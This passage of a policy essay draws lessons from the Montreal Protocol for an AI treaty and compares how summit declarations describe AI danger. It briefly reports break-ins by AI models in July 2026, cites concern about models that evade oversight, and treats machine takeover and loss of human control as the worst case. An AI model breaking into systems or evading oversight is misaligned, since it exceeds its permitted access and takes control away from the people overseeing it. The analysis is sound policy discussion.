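The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Every country has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. People who hope for an AI treaty favor this example because governments acted before most of the damage was done.

The economics were exceptionally favourable. An American government analysis from the late 1980s estimated the long-run costs and benefits to the US, mainly from preventing skin cancer:

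| Choice | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US acts alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion | 65 |
| All countries join | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 170 |

The US gained from restricting ozone-depleting chemicals regardless of what other countries did, so it had no reason to wait for them. DuPont, the largest producer, could also expect to sell the substitutes. By contrast, a country that stops developing frontier AI alone gives up large benefits and still faces the danger from its rivals, and nobody sells a safe substitute. Better alignment methods could provide one if they made models safe without making them less useful.

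Fear also helped. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the images alarmed people who had ignored the chemistry. The break-ins by AI models in July 2026 may have had a similar effect, since the US proposed its alert system two months later, but they did not persuade Trump to support limits.

The protocol also punished countries that didn't join by restricting trade with them, and later paid poorer countries to comply. The US and its allies control most of the chip supply and could use it in a similar way. But they already restrict chip sales to China, so threatening to do so would give China no reason to sign.

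The Montreal Protocol was also easier to enforce because banned gases mix into the air, where scientists can detect them from the other side of the world, as they did in 2018. A secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace. The most useful lesson may be that the protocol's first version was weak. It required countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals, and governments tightened it within three years. An incident channel could be a similar start for AI, if the technology develops slowly enough for governments to improve the channel.

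### "Catastrophic" and "existential" in the official texts

None of the agreements describes the danger as existential or mentions extinction, although hundreds of scientists and company leaders had warned of extinction five months before the Bletchley summit.

| Text | Who joined | Binding | How it describes the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
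| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | No | "severe risks", including models that evade oversight |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Countries that ratify it | Yes | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or Britain | No | No mention of catastrophe |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | No | Mostly about access and benefits |
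| US–China announcements, 2026 | Two countries | No | "risks and benefits" |

Vague wording helped governments agree at Bletchley. A government worried about terrorists and one worried about a takeover by machines could both sign a sentence about catastrophic harm without settling how bad the worst case was. But the sentence did not justify any particular sacrifice. Under Parfit's weighting, a government that believed there was even a small risk of extinction would have reason to give up a great deal, while one that feared a costly cyberattack might just buy better security.

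The wording became milder as more countries joined the later summits, but that does not prove that strong language had kept countries away. The hosts also chose different subjects, and the US changed its policy when Trump returned to office. In Paris, the US refused to sign because it objected to regulation as such, and Britain wanted stronger language on security. A text that called AI an existential threat would probably attract fewer signatures today, but removing the word "catastrophic" did not lead countries to agree to more demanding commitments.

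Officials also refer to the worst case by talking about "human control", a phrase used by Xi and often heard at the UN. Human control is what people would lose if AI systems took over, and a government can endorse keeping it without estimating how many people might die. This makes it a promising basis for an agreement. But the phrase doesn't specify which humans should be in control, so a dictator who ran a country through obedient machines would fully meet the requirement.
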